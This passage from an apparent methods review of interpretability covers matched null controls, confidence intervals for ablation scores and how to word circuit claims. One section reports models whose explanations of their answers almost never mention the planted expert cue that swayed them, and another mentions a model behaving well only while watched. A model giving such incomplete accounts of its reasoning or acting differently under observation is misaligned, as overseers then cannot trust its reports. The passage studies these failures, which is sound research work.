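A second audit covered 30 papers. Again, the two coders found no paper with a dedicated section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed a section in the main text. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed assumptions and 0.43 on whether it used a score in place of them (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score this way. When another coder graded the same records, agreement with the earlier codes on disclosure fell to 0.08.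 Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. That is possible, but an unclear coding rule would also produce low agreement.

The proposal doesn't depend on the audits. A reader who saw "we assume that the patch activates no dormant pathway" would know what to check, and Makelov and colleagues' result would have been less of a surprise. But disclosure can't help with assumptions that nobody thinks of. The original name-completion study would probably never have listed "an average over seven prompts per template is close enough". Stating an assumption also takes much less work than testing it. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate and would leave it to reviewers to object.

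### Fixing the control and the site in advance

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a stricter rule. Every positive result needs a control that carries no information about the variable's identity but otherwise matches the real intervention as closely as the method allows. Since a perfect match isn't possible, the researcher must also measure and report the remaining differences. Eftekharizadeh applies the rule to models' explanations of their own answers. Each multiple-choice question comes with a sentence saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they chose it, the models hardly ever mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh tests whether the computation that writes the explanation uses the cue anyway.

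To test this, the researcher intervenes during the explanation and subtracts the effect of a matched null:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the effect on the output, $I_C$ is an intervention meant to act through the cue, and $I_0$ is the null, an intervention built by the same procedure but without information specific to the cue. If the claim is based on a few important components, the null is an intervention on other components from similar layers that matter about as much in general. If it is based on patching from another run, the null is a patch from a run with a different cue. If it is based on a direction that predicts the cue, the null uses a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled cue labels.

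In the strongest case, the direction predicted the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and intervening along it had a larger effect than intervening along a random direction with matching geometry in all three repetitions. Many researchers would have stopped testing there. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect, so at most 24 to 39 per cent of it could be due to the cue's identity. Eftekharizadeh doesn't count this as enough to establish that the explanation uses the cue.

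A control loses much of its value if the researcher can keep trying layers until one beats it. Eftekharizadeh therefore divides the questions into three groups, one for building the method, one for settling remaining choices such as the layer, and one for a single final test. Eftekharizadeh also forbids choosing a layer because the intervention works there. The searches for small circuits do almost the opposite, since they optimise the effect of deleting parts.

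Passing the test doesn't prove a claim either. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real intervention and its null changed the activations by different amounts, even though both directions had length one. In that comparison, the cue also differed in whether it agreed with the answer being explained. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass with both alternative explanations and doesn't change the rule after seeing the result.

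A failed test means only "not established", because the explanation might use the cue through a route that the intervention missed. That is the right way to read one failure, but it means the method can't show that a model *doesn't* use something, which a safety researcher may badly want to know. The method also needs a variable whose labels can be shuffled, and the equivalent is less obvious for a claim like "these heads do the task".

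### Confidence intervals for a stated set of interventions

The other proposals say little about how many runs a score needs. Asiaee addresses this by writing the reported score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs *and* a stated distribution of interventions, then putting a confidence interval around it. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of runs fixed in advance, a standard bound says that an interval of plus or minus $\varepsilon$ with error probability $\delta$ needs

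$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For plus or minus 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, that is 738.

Researchers rarely decide in advance how many prompts to test. They look at the results after, say, 100 prompts and may stop if they like them, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too narrow. Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often someone looks. One version narrows faster when the scores vary little, and it needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in the experiments. Researchers can also test more of the interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they reweight the results to match the distribution they declared.

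Asiaee's experiments show how much that distribution matters. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a small digit classifier, then swapped activations from another image into both the reduced network and the original, choosing each remaining unit with probability $p$. The experiments tested whether the two networks still matched after the swap.

| How the units were chosen | Agreement at $p = 0.1$ | Agreement at $p = 0.5$ |
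|---|---|---|
| Kept those that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Kept units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

Even random removal gets a certificate of at least 0.90 under the mild swaps, after only 249 runs, but no method in the comparison gets one under the severe swaps. The claim "this abstraction is at least 90 per cent faithful" is therefore incomplete without the value of $p$, and a certificate that random removal can also get is little evidence of an explanation's quality.

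The method's results for name completion in GPT-2 small need the same caution. Restoring three heads recovered 96.4 per cent of the clean behaviour, compared with 97.2 per cent for thirteen. But restoring late heads also brings in the results of earlier computation, so the narrow interval around 96.4 per cent doesn't show that three heads do the task alone. The score also caps recovery at 100 per cent, so a circuit that overshoots to 130 per cent on every prompt would look perfect. Overshooting is one of the failures Miller and colleagues found in this task.

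Asiaee says the intervals solve an estimation problem, not an identification problem. They would show whether two circuits scoring 0.96 and 0.97 really differ, but a precise score can still come from an intervention that doesn't test the claim.

### Whether usefulness is enough

Some researchers would question whether claims need to be matched to interventions this carefully. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that the field should judge methods by their performance on measurable tasks where success would bring it closer to its ultimate goals, a position Joshi and colleagues discuss as the main alternative to their own. According to this objection, if a direction in a model's activations reliably makes it refuse harmful requests, it matters little whether that direction is the model's own variable for refusal. Shlegeris drew a similar lesson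 from causal scrubbing.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the cases people care about. Several internal explanations may work equally well on the test task, and some of them will fail elsewhere. They cite 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on sparse autoencoder features failed when the data changed. They think knowing which explanation is right would let researchers predict such failures before deployment.

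The risk raised in the reply is real, but someone with a practical aim can also test the method directly on changed data, without learning the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues concede that extensive testing partly addresses the problem, and that nobody has yet shown that their framework predicts in advance which changes will cause failure. The case for identifying the mechanism is strongest when researchers can't test the situation they fear, such as a model behaving well only while people are watching it.

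The pragmatic view is a good guide to what is worth studying, but it doesn't justify stronger wording. If adding a direction prevents harmful answers on ten datasets, the result supports the claim that it does so on those datasets, which may be all an engineer needs. Lin and Liu likewise exempt papers that describe their results without causal language.

### Grading one result

Suppose a researcher picks out 20 of a network's 144 attention heads. When the researcher replaces the outputs of the other 124 heads with their averages and leaves the MLP layers intact, the network keeps 85 per cent of its logit difference. This table shows what the researcher could claim from this result alone, and how each of three further results would change that claim.

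| Further result | Wording it permits | Wording it rules out or leaves unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| None | "With the other heads at their averages on these prompts, 85 per cent of the logit difference remains." | "These 20 heads perform the task." |
| Random sets of 20 keep 10 per cent | "These heads preserve far more of the preference than comparable heads do." | "The model relies only on these heads." |
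| Random sets of 20 keep 80 per cent | "Most of the preference survives whichever 20 heads remain; these do slightly better." | "We have found the circuit for the task." |
| Resampling the other heads leaves 40 per cent | "These heads preserve 85 per cent with the others at their averages, and 40 per cent with the others' activations from different prompts." | "These heads are sufficient", without naming the ablation |

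The headline figure for the selected heads is 85 per cent whether random sets keep 10 per cent or 80 per cent. In the first case, the selected heads recover 75 of the 90 points that a random set loses, or 83 per cent. In the second, they recover only 5 of 20 points, or 25 per cent.

The researcher could then find out why random sets do so well by averaging all 144 heads at once. If the score stays near 80 per cent, the heads contribute little to these answers, perhaps because the last word of the prompt nearly determines the answer and the MLP layers can process that word without the heads. If the score falls sharply, many different sets of heads are each enough to produce most of it.

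Even the favourable comparison with 10 per cent needs qualifying if a search chose the heads. There are about $10^{24}$ ways to choose 20 heads from 144, so the best set will beat a typical random set partly through selection. Testing the chosen set on new prompts would show whether the advantage lasts. Running the same search on a nonsense task, as Drori did, would show whether it can return a circuit for a behaviour that the network doesn't have.

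The 40 per cent under resampling doesn't invalidate the 85 per cent under averaging. If the full logit difference is 4 on every prompt, averaging leaves 3.4, which favours the right answer by about 30 to 1, and resampling leaves 1.6, or about 5 to 1. These heads still push towards the right answer under resampling, but the resampled heads may be pushing towards the answers to other prompts. The averages may also have favoured the right answer. Testing random sets of heads under resampling would show how much of the 40 per cent is specific to these heads. The result would be strong if random sets kept 5 per cent, but would mean little if they kept 38 per cent.

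None of this shows that the 20 heads are necessary, because the researcher hasn't yet removed them from the intact network. If most of the logit difference survived that removal, the researcher could claim only that these heads can do much of the task under mean ablation, and that the network can do it without them.
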